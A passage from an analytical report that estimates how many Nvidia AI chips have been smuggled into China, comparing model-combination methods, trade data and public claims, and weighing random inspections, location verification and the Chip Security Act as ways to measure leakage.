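Neither model produced that number. Averaging the two models' draws narrows the interval because a very high draw from one is usually paired with a more ordinary draw from the other.

Averaging also raises the median above what the models' weights would suggest. The diversion model has more weight, which alone would put the result closer to its median of 530,000 than to the resale model's 700,000. But both distributions have a long upper tail, so their means are well above their medians, at roughly 660,000 and 890,000 if they are lognormal. Averaging preserves the means but shortens the tail, which pulls the median up towards the mean. Epoch AI acknowledges both effects.

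A mixture combines the models differently. In each round, the computer picks one model at random, with a 60% chance of picking the diversion model, and uses that model's draw unchanged. In the example above, the round would count as either 300,000 or 1.2 million. The table compares the results, using lognormal approximations for the last two rows.

| Distribution | Median (H100e) | 90% interval |
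|---|---|---|
| Diversion model | 530,000 | 180,000 to 1.6 million |
| Resale model | 700,000 | 230,000 to 2.3 million |
| Average of the draws, as published | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |
| Mixture of the two models | About 590,000 | About 190,000 to 1.9 million |
| Average of the logarithms of the draws | About 590,000 | About 270,000 to 1.3 million |

(With weights of 60% and 40%, the same approximations also come very close to the published combination.)

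If the two models are independent measurements of the same quantity, their errors partly cancel and a narrower interval is justified. Averaging the logarithms would then suit such skewed quantities better, and it would leave the median at about 590,000. But if the doubt is about which model to believe, a mixture is more appropriate, because there is no reason for an error in the detection rate to offset an error in the sales per seller.

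The mixture seems the safer choice, given how much guesswork went into both models. It lowers the median by only about 70,000, but it raises the chance that the total is below 290,000 H100e from 5% to about 15%. This is another reason to doubt that the total is "almost certain" to exceed the sum of the known cases.

### The 1.5 gigawatts

The SemiAnalysis figure of 1.5 gigawatts excludes chips Nvidia designed to comply with the US rules, such as the H20. The number of chips it represents depends on how much power each one uses. At about 1.25 kilowatts per H100, including its share of the server, 1.5 gigawatts would run 1.2 million H100s. If all the chips were B200s, at about 1.75 kilowatts each, 1.5 gigawatts would run about 860,000 of them, with the computing power of 2.1 million H100s. These numbers would be lower if the 1.5 gigawatts includes power for cooling.

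Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs* gives a higher chip count. The count is based on only one kilowatt of power per chip, which leaves little or nothing for the rest of the server.

The figure is higher than Epoch AI's, but it covers almost a year more. If smuggling continued in 2026 at the rate Epoch AI estimated for 2025, the total would reach about 1.1 million H100e by the end of the year, close to the low end of the converted range.

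SemiAnalysis builds its estimate from supply-chain data, so it could be a more independent check on the other three estimates than they are on one another. Outsiders can't easily use it that way, because the underlying model is a commercial product that relies partly on private sources. In the follow-up *No Red Flags*, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) explain that the firm has consistently seen far more GPUs leave the factories than it can find in data centres outside China. This subtraction has the same weakness as the one for China alone. The world had about 20 million H100e of AI chips by the time of the spring 2026 estimates, so overlooking 5% of them, perhaps in unannounced data centres, would create a gap of a million H100e.

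The follow-up also presents public trade statistics, in which China records 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan as Taiwan reports shipping there. Nanos and colleagues attribute the mismatch to China's practice of recording where goods were made, and they accept that ordinary servers make up some of the gap. The ratio is therefore poor evidence of how much smuggling there is.

The prices are more informative. For Malaysia and Indonesia, the total value of the servers divided by their number is $350,000 to $450,000, far too much for ordinary machines. This average rose steeply in 2026. The $3 billion Malaysian gap lacked this kind of evidence, but these prices mostly cover a later period.

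Nanos and colleagues put the value visible in the trade statistics at about $11 billion or more in 2026. At $400,000 a server, that would buy about 27,500 servers containing 220,000 chips, equivalent to some 550,000 H100e if all the chips were Blackwells. The 40,000 licensed H200s would account for only about $2 billion of the total. But the $11 billion isn't an exact measure of leakage, because the researchers describe "many" but not all of the shipments as direct imports into China, and because it excludes chips re-exported from the United States, which they believe are the largest source.

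### The claim of 240,000 chips

The Information's November 2026 report *How Jensen Huang's Yearslong Ties to Alice Huang* makes the largest claim about a single intermediary. It says that Alice Huang, who is not related to Jensen Huang, helped arrange the shipment of 240,000 banned chips for at least $7.5 billion. Most were H100s and H200s, according to Tom's Hardware's *Alice Huang reportedly instrumental in securing over $7.5 billion*.

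If all 240,000 H100e arrived, they would amount to more than a third of Epoch AI's median. Adding the roughly 39,000 H100e that prosecutors say reached China in other cases would bring the total to about 279,000, assuming no overlap. If the true total were at the bottom of Epoch AI's interval, these cases would then account for almost all the smuggling.

The word of two people is weak evidence for such a large number. The chip count and the dollar value are consistent, since $7.5 billion divided by 240,000 is about $31,000 a chip, the same as in the Super Micro case. But they may agree only because somebody calculated one from the other.

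Accounts also differ on what the $7.5 billion bought. EconoTimes' *Nvidia chips worth at least $7.5 billion reach China, YTN reports* (2026), which relays a Korean broadcast about the story, describes a network that supplied either chips or access to their computing power. It adds that the account didn't establish how much had physically reached China. Any chips that customers rented in Malaysia would not count as leakage.

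Nobody has shown how many of the 240,000 were among Megaspeed's imports, which were worth at least $4.6 billion. Even if the $7.5 billion includes all of those imports, about $2.9 billion must have gone through other companies. Leong's (2026) interview with The Information's Asia bureau chief, *Nvidia, Jensen Huang & China Chip Smuggling Explained with Jing Yang*, also refers to a gap that suggests other intermediaries were involved.

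China Money Network's *China AI Financing Records Link $270 Million in Servers* (2026) summarises a Reuters review of a central-bank registry of equipment that borrowers had pledged or leased. Reuters found records of some of the hardware held in China by companies linked to Alice Huang's family and associates. The filings list up to $270 million worth of servers and modules, less than 4% of the $7.5 billion. They don't record when the equipment entered China or whether it contained restricted chips.

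One of the leases covers 128 servers with 1,024 graphics processors and lists their combined computing power as 989 petaflops, or a little under one petaflop each. That matches the H100's speed on 16-bit numbers. But the H800 is equally fast on them, so the chips could be H800s that arrived legally.

### What share of China's computing power is it?

Epoch AI describes its median as roughly a third of China's computing power and also as about 3% of the world's. The first figure depends on what one counts as China's. Excluding smuggled chips and hardware abroad, Chinese companies had about 1.16 million H100e at the end of 2025, up from about 244,000 at the start of 2024, according to Epoch AI estimates quoted in Chip Briefing's *Weekly*, a newsletter. Here is how 660,000 H100e of smuggled chips compares with several totals, each of which includes them:

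| Compared with | Total (H100e) | Smuggled share |
|---|---|---|
| All AI chips in the world | About 20 million | 3% |
| Chips that Chinese companies own or rent, including abroad | About 3.05 million | 22% |
| Chips inside China | About 1.82 million | 36% |
| Chips that China added in 2024 and 2025 | About 1.58 million | 42% |

The second row combines Epoch AI's smuggling estimate with ChinaTalk's figures for legal, Chinese-made and rented chips. ChinaTalk's rental estimate is very uncertain. The share would be 16% if the row used ChinaTalk's smuggling estimate instead.

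Across Epoch AI's full interval, the smuggled share of computing power in China ranges from 20% to 58%. At the top of that range, smugglers would have supplied more than legal imports and Chinese factories combined.

Grunewald and Fist compared smuggled chips only with what China acquired in 2024. Their median estimates were 10% of the capacity for training models (range 1% to 40%) and 6% of the capacity for running them (range 1% to 30%). The share for running models is lower because China was also importing the H20, which is better suited to that use.

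In November 2026, Grunewald wrote that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together probably made up almost half of China's AI computing power. That is close to the 52% that ChinaTalk's figures imply. Most of that share is rented hardware, though, so the statement can't be used as an estimate of leakage.

### Is smuggling "a drop in the bucket"?

Nvidia has maintained that smuggling is minor, but its account has changed. In May 2025 Jensen Huang said, "There's no evidence of any AI chip diversion." *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026) reports his argument that a Grace Blackwell system weighs nearly two tonnes and that buyers monitor themselves carefully. His statement was too strong even then, because Singapore had charged three men over diverted servers that February. Weight also does little to stop someone who can book air freight under a false description.

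By October 2026 Nvidia was calling smuggling "a drop in the bucket", according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. Lava, an Israeli security firm, had identified 32 of the banned B300 chips on China Telecom's network, though it could not tell where they physically were. When Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged smuggling to senators on 3 December, he added that "along the path, there are sources of leakages". Nvidia has therefore conceded that some chips are smuggled, and the disagreement is now about how many.

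Nvidia also argues that smuggled systems are hard to run because it won't service them. ChinaTalk says it is unclear how much smuggled hardware is usable in large clusters, or how easily other engineers can repair it. If many machines are idle, smuggling adds less to China's computing capacity than the totals suggest, though the number of chips that arrived is the same. But buyers who offer several times the American price for a server presumably expect it to work.

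Whether leakage is plausibly a "drop" in the bucket, as Nvidia put it, depends on what it is compared with. If a drop means 1% or less of worldwide sales, and the world's stock of AI chips is a rough stand-in for what Nvidia and its rivals have sold, leakage would have to be below 200,000 H100e. Epoch AI's published distribution gives that only about a 1% chance, and the mixture gives it about 6%. Its median of 3% is still a small share of sales, so from a seller's point of view Nvidia's phrase is exaggerated but not absurd.

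If Nvidia's 1% is a share of China's stock, it comes to less than 12,000 H100e. Even on the most cautious reading of the criminal cases, the goods that prosecutors say reached China come to about 39,000 H100e, or 3% of the chips there, which is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's figure. Nvidia could be right only if most of those allegations are false or greatly exaggerated and almost nothing else got through.

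## What data would give a better total?

Researchers have to guess many things that companies or governments could count. Companies already have some of this data in their files. The rest doesn't exist, because nobody has checked whether the chips in a representative sample of exports are still where they should be.

| Unknown | Data that would reduce it | Who holds it now |
|---|---|---|
| How many controlled chips went abroad, and to whom | Sales and deliveries by serial number | Nvidia, server makers and distributors, each in part |
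| Who owns a chip after its first sale | Notices of re-export and resale | Buyers and sellers; no central record |
| What share of exported chips is missing | Physical checks of randomly chosen chips | Nobody |
| Whether a chip is still in its declared region | Signed replies to location requests | Nvidia and customers who use such software |
| Whether a missing chip simply broke | Repair, warranty and scrap records | Nvidia, server makers and data-centre operators |
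| What share of leakage has come to light | Serial numbers of chips seen in China | Chinese dealers and owners; investigators have a few |

### A list of chips and their owners

A credible count of Megaspeed's chips would need a list of their serial numbers, and an estimate of all leakage would need a list covering every controlled chip exported. Nvidia and other designers could give BIS the serial numbers, and server makers could add which server each chip went into and who received it. The list would have to cover chips as well as servers, because a smuggler can remove the GPUs and leave the labelled case behind.

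A list of first sales goes out of date as soon as somebody resells a server, and no general rule requires a Malaysian company to tell BIS when it sells hardware to another Malaysian company. A duty to notify BIS of every export, re-export and change of ownership would fill this gap. Smugglers would ignore it or lie, so the notices alone wouldn't measure leakage. But the last owner on record would have to produce the chips or explain where they went, even if it had sold them without telling BIS.

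Congress has considered a narrower duty in the Chip Security Act, a bill on tracking exported chips. An early text, available from the House Select Committee on China, would have made licence holders report any "credible information" that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to a different user or showed signs of tampering. These reports would give investigators useful leads, but a company can report only what it happens to learn, and many chips go to countries where the exporter doesn't need a licence.

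Repair records would help separate smuggled chips from broken ones. They can also expose a customer that falsely claims to be running its chips. CNAS assumed that 5% of A100s in heavy use fail each year. At that rate, a customer running 10,000 of them should have about 500 failures a year. A customer that never asks for a repair may be keeping its chips in boxes, or may no longer have them. Records of software updates are weaker evidence, because the owner can download an update in one country and install it in another.

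Serial numbers from inside China would be especially valuable because they could replace the guess about the detection rate with an estimate. If investigators read the serial numbers of 100 smuggled chips in Chinese data centres and found that 25 belonged to known schemes, they would estimate the detection rate at about 25%. The 95% confidence interval would be roughly 17% to 35%, much narrower than the range Epoch AI has to assume. However, the 100 chips would have to be a representative sample, and dealers have good reason to hide the serial numbers.

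### Why random checks are better than tips for measuring

Here is a hypothetical example. One million controlled chips have gone abroad, and BIS draws 1,000 serial numbers from the list at random. Inspectors look for all 1,000 chips and can't find 50, or 5%. Applied to the full million, that is 50,000 missing chips. The margin of error at 95% confidence is:

> 1.96 × √(0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 1.35 percentage points

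The estimate is therefore 50,000 missing chips, give or take about 14,000. The high end of that range is less than twice the low end, compared with more than five times for Epoch AI's interval. Nobody has to guess how many smugglers have escaped detection, because chips from undetected schemes are as likely to be in the sample as any others.

Inspectors find more missing chips per visit when they follow up tips, which is the sensible way to catch smugglers, but their results can't give a total. If they visit 20 suspicious companies that bought 10,000 chips and find 4,000 gone, the shortfall is 40%. Applying that rate to all 1 million exported chips would give 400,000 missing, while assuming that every other company is honest would give 4,000, and the visits don't show which estimate is closer to the true total.

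Random checks can still concentrate on risky buyers, as long as inspectors know each chip's chance of selection and correct for it. Suppose large cloud companies hold 900,000 of the million chips and small firms hold 100,000, and inspectors draw 500 from each group:

| Group | Chips exported | Missing from 500 checked | Estimated total missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large cloud companies | 900,000 | 5 (1%) | 9,000 |
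| Small firms | 100,000 | 200 (40%) | 40,000 |
| Both | 1,000,000 | 205 | 49,000 |

The margin of error falls to about 9,000, although the inspectors still check only 1,000 chips. An analyst who forgot the correction would see that 205 of the 1,000 chips were missing and report a total of 205,000.

The absolute error grows with the number of chips exported. If 5 million chips had been exported, a simple sample of 1,000 with 50 missing would give an estimate of 250,000 missing chips, plus or minus about 68,000. That would still be a big improvement on the existing estimates.

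### How the sample could mislead

The 14,000 covers only the luck of the draw. Other problems could matter more:

| Complication, with invented figures | Estimated missing chips |
|---|---|
| None | 50,000, give or take 14,000 |
| Inspectors draw 125 whole servers and 6 are missing | 48,000, with a range of about 18,000 to 100,000 |
| Inspectors check 50 chips at each of 20 sites and one site is empty | 50,000, with a range of about 1,000 to 250,000 |
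| 100 of the 1,000 chips are at sites that refuse entry | 50,000 to 150,000, before sampling error |
| 2% of the chips that inspectors "found" are fakes | 69,000 |
| 30 of the 50 missing chips have an innocent explanation | 20,000 |

The second and third rows show the effect of clustering. A smuggler normally takes a whole server, and sometimes everything at a site, so checking eight chips in one server gives inspectors little more information than checking one. Clustering isn't a problem if inspectors draw chips one at a time from the full list. But 1,000 chips chosen that way could be in hundreds of buildings, and there will be pressure to save money by checking many chips in a few places. For the same effort, inspectors usually learn more by visiting more sites and checking fewer chips at each.

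Refusals are harder to deal with because the companies that refuse are probably not typical. Leaving out their chips would mean assuming that these companies are as honest as the others. Counting those chips as missing would encourage companies to cooperate, but it would make the estimate too high if some refused for a legitimate reason, such as secret work for their own governments.

An inspector fooled by dummy servers like those in the Super Micro case would count smuggled chips as present, which would make the estimate too low.

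As many chips could easily go missing for innocent reasons as through smuggling. If owners threw broken chips away without reporting it, a 5% failure rate could account for all 50 missing chips in the example. Other missing chips might be in transit, awaiting repair or listed under the wrong number. Inspectors would have to follow up every missing chip before calling it diverted, and even then some of the diverted chips would have gone to Russia or another country instead of China.

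Rehman (2026), who has no legal training, argues in the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that inspections should also be random or at very short notice, as some nuclear inspections are, because otherwise a company can move the evidence before the auditors arrive. Rehman objects that the House committee's text calls only for "periodic" inspections.

### Asking a chip where it is

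Location verification could check far more chips than inspectors could visit. The method works as follows:

1. A trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark server, sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back. The signature shows which chip replied, and the random number prevents anyone from reusing an old answer.
3. The server measures how long the reply took. No signal travels faster than light, so each millisecond of the round trip allows a distance of at most 150 kilometres. Through optical fibre, the limit is about 100 kilometres.

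If a chip answers a server in Johor, in southern Malaysia, within 10 milliseconds, it is at most 1,500 kilometres away. China's southern coast is farther than that, so the chip can't be in China. If the reply takes 30 milliseconds, the chip could be in Shenzhen or on a slow network in Johor.

Someone cheating can delay a reply but can't make it arrive sooner than physics allows. The weak point is the secret key, because someone who managed to copy it could use a computer in Johor to answer for a chip in Shanghai. The method is also poor at distinguishing nearby places such as Hong Kong and Shenzhen, where even a one-millisecond reply doesn't show which side of the border the chip is on.

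An analyst could use fast replies to count the chips that are definitely outside China. A chip that doesn't reply quickly may be smuggled, switched off, broken or on a network with no internet connection. If 900,000 of a million chips reply quickly, inspectors should draw their sample from the other 100,000. Combining location checks with inspections would probably give a much better total than either method alone.

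Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that the company had "developed and deployed" its own system, Fleet Intelligence, to help detect and prevent smuggling (*Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026). The statement doesn't give the number of chips that use the system or the number it has found in the wrong place. Huang also said that no company could stop smuggling alone and offered to share information with the government.

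Fleet Intelligence seems to have grown out of monitoring software that Reuters described in December 2025. The software was optional for customers. It tracked their chips' performance and estimated the chips' location from the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers. Nvidia planned to start with Blackwell chips because the older Hopper and Ampere generations had fewer of the security features needed to prove a chip's identity.

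If those limits still apply, Fleet Intelligence would miss the Hopper and Ampere chips (Ampere is the A100's generation) that make up most of the existing estimates. Its data would also be biased, because the system is voluntary and smugglers won't sign up. Honest customers could use it to prove that their chips are in place, but a chip missing from the system wouldn't necessarily be smuggled, since its owner might not want to share data with Nvidia.

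### Security, privacy and trust

Nvidia describes its position on built-in controls as "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." The advocacy group CAIS Action Fund responds in *The Chip Security Act* that the bill of that name explicitly forbids such features. It quotes a clause saying the bill may not be read as requiring a kill switch or a geofencing mechanism, which disables a chip outside a permitted area.

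The reply is a little too strong. Congressman Bill Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), a version of the bill offered in June, contains a similar clause. Under that clause, nothing in the section may be read as directing the Commerce Secretary to require features that hinder a chip's function or meaningfully undermine its cybersecurity. This means the section doesn't require a kill switch, but the clause doesn't prohibit one.

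The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that the location feature itself, even without a kill switch, would give attackers a new way in, and that the damage could spread to allied countries using the same chips. That is a reasonable worry about any software that runs on millions of machines and answers messages from outside. Keeping the program very small and letting outsiders inspect its code can reduce the risk but not eliminate it. Random inspections avoid the problem, though they cost more per chip.

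Privacy is easier to protect. A customer might not want the US government or Nvidia to know how many chips it runs, or where. But the landmark server needs only the chip's identity and the reply time, not what the chip is computing, and it could report only whether the chip is provably outside China. A full list of owners and addresses is much more sensitive, and thieves or foreign spies would want it too.

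Trust may be the hardest problem, because foreign customers have to believe that the American system does only what it is supposed to do. Some might prefer chips from another country. Huizenga's version lets the Commerce Secretary waive the requirements if they unduly burden American competitiveness, after giving Congress 30 days' notice and a quantitative analysis. A waiver would protect sales but leave the data incomplete.

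Doubts about whether the technology works are less convincing. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Congressman Bill Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him "yeah, of course we can do this" in private technical discussions, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which relays an MIT Technology Review interview. Foster co-sponsors the bill, the representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when asked to confirm his account. However, Foster dealt with the company on the technical questions, and Huang now says that Nvidia has deployed technology for the same purpose.

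### Does BIS have enough inspectors?

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told Congress in July that his enforcement staff had more cases and leads than they could handle. The unit should be "orders of magnitude larger", he said. Kessler's *FY27 BIS Budget* (2026) gives its size and the increase that the administration wants:

| BIS enforcement unit | 2026 fiscal year | Requested for 2027 |
|---|---|---|
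| Budget | $122 million | $301 million |
| Positions | 299 | 669 |
| Officials stationed overseas | 25 | 65 |

The law firm Torres Trade Law puts the agency's total budget for 2026 at $235 million. About half goes to the enforcement unit, whose staff enforce the rules on every controlled product, from aircraft parts to software.

Most of the new positions would be for investigating cases. The 2027 request includes 290 more enforcement agents and 57 positions for generating leads and prosecuting cases, according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027*. The new staff would find more smuggling, but the estimate of the total would improve only if some of them also did random checks.

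The agency's *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025) calls end-use checks, its inspections of foreign buyers, a "critical element" of its efforts. Kessler's testimony doesn't give the current number of checks, but BIS made about 1,000 in 2021, which is a rough guide to how much work a sample would take. If the 1,000 chips in the hypothetical sample were at 200 sites, checking them would take a fifth as many visits. Each visit would probably take longer, since inspectors would have to open machines and read serial numbers, but a yearly sample looks possible even for an agency of this size.

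BIS may find it hard to spare the people. In a July 2026 letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren said the Commerce Department had lost about 20% of its staff. She also asked how many people had left BIS, so the 20% may not apply to the agency itself. According to her letter, licence applications took an average of 62 days to process in 2025, up from 38 in 2023. The agency processed 30,500 applications in 2025, about a fifth fewer than its yearly average from 2019 to 2023. GAO found that BIS had no long-term workforce plan and had last done an agency-wide planning exercise in 2016.

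More staff would not give American officials access inside China. They can inspect a Chinese company only with Beijing's cooperation, and they would mostly be checking buyers who had applied for a licence, unlike the owners of smuggled servers. A random sample avoids this problem because inspectors can check outside China whether chips are still where they should be. Inspectors in Malaysia, for example, can discover that a chip has left Johor without entering a data centre in Shanghai.

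### The Chip Security Act in December 2026

On 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. The text includes the Chip Security Act, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026), a Swedish summary of reports by the South China Morning Post and others. The Act was close to passing but not yet law, because the House Rules Committee was due to take up the bill on 9 December and both chambers still had to vote on it.

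The Chip Security Act had broad support. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version by 42 votes to 0 (The Lobby News, *Chip Security Act*, 2025). By July, senators were planning to add it to the Senate's defence bill, along with the AI Overwatch Act and the MATCH Act, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a news report on Senator Banks' website. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the chip measures on 3 December, the day Huang testified to his committee (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). The other two bills restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment and would not help much with counting smuggled chips.

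Huizenga's June amendment shows what kind of data the Act could produce, though the negotiators may have changed it since. Within a year of becoming law, it would require a "chip security mechanism" for every covered data-centre chip that someone exports, re-exports or transfers within a foreign country. The Commerce Department could choose among several kinds:

- regular audits or inventories at the approved site;
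- statements by an American or other trusted company that all its chips are accounted for;
- location checks through a landmark server;
- any other method that shows with "significant confidence" that a chip has not gone to a forbidden destination.

The Act's usefulness for measurement will depend on the method chosen. A statement that everything is in order gives an analyst only one answer per company, while location checks could give a result for every chip. The department could also vary the method by region and company, so the results might not be comparable.

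The most useful provisions are optional. The amendment says that the Commerce Secretary "may" keep a record of each chip's location and current user, and may require companies to supply the information. This record could become the register that CNAS proposed in 2023. Rehman thinks the record should be compulsory. The House committee's March text also required reports to BIS when a mechanism fails to confirm a chip's location, but these became optional in June.

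The timetable is also slow. If the president signs the bill in late December 2026 and the June deadlines survive, the Commerce Department will have to send Congress a first report in July 2027 and issue a final rule in December 2027. The original bill of May 2025 allowed only 180 days for the mechanisms. Stronger mechanisms might not become compulsory until the end of 2030. A chip already in a foreign data centre would be covered only if somebody moved or sold it, and the Act could do nothing about a chip that reached China in 2024. The Act could eventually give a good estimate of new leakage, but researchers would still have to estimate the stock from earlier years in other ways.

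### Publishing totals without exposing cases

BIS could publish useful figures without naming companies. A yearly table might give the number of controlled chips exported to each region, the number randomly sampled, and how many of the sampled chips inspectors found, failed to find or couldn't check. It should list innocent losses separately and give the estimated total with its margin of error. Outsiders could then redo the calculation and debate how to count refused inspections.

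Publishing the table six months or a year late would avoid warning suspects, and BIS could keep the sampled serial numbers and sites secret. Figures for a country with only one or two large buyers could reveal what those buyers own, so BIS would have to combine them with figures for other countries in the region.

Publishing sales totals could also reveal individual companies' sales. If a total covers only Nvidia and AMD, each can subtract its own sales to learn the other's. Rounding the figures and combining several chip models would help. The published share of missing chips reveals very little by itself, because it doesn't show how many chips anyone sold.

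Congressman John Moolenaar's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), offered to the House defence bill in June, is a partial model for this. It would have the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence publish measures of AI hardware in China and other "countries of concern", and put anything too sensitive to publish in a classified annex for Congress.

As drafted, though, the proposal asks for one estimate of all the AI hardware located in those countries or owned by their companies, which wouldn't give a figure for leakage. The estimate would combine smuggled H100s with legal H20s, Huawei's chips, servers that Chinese companies own in Malaysia, and hardware in Russia and Iran. Splitting the total by country, maker and licence status would make it useful to researchers. Even a rounded count of unlicensed American-designed chips in mainland China would be more useful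 for measuring leakage than the rest of that breakdown.
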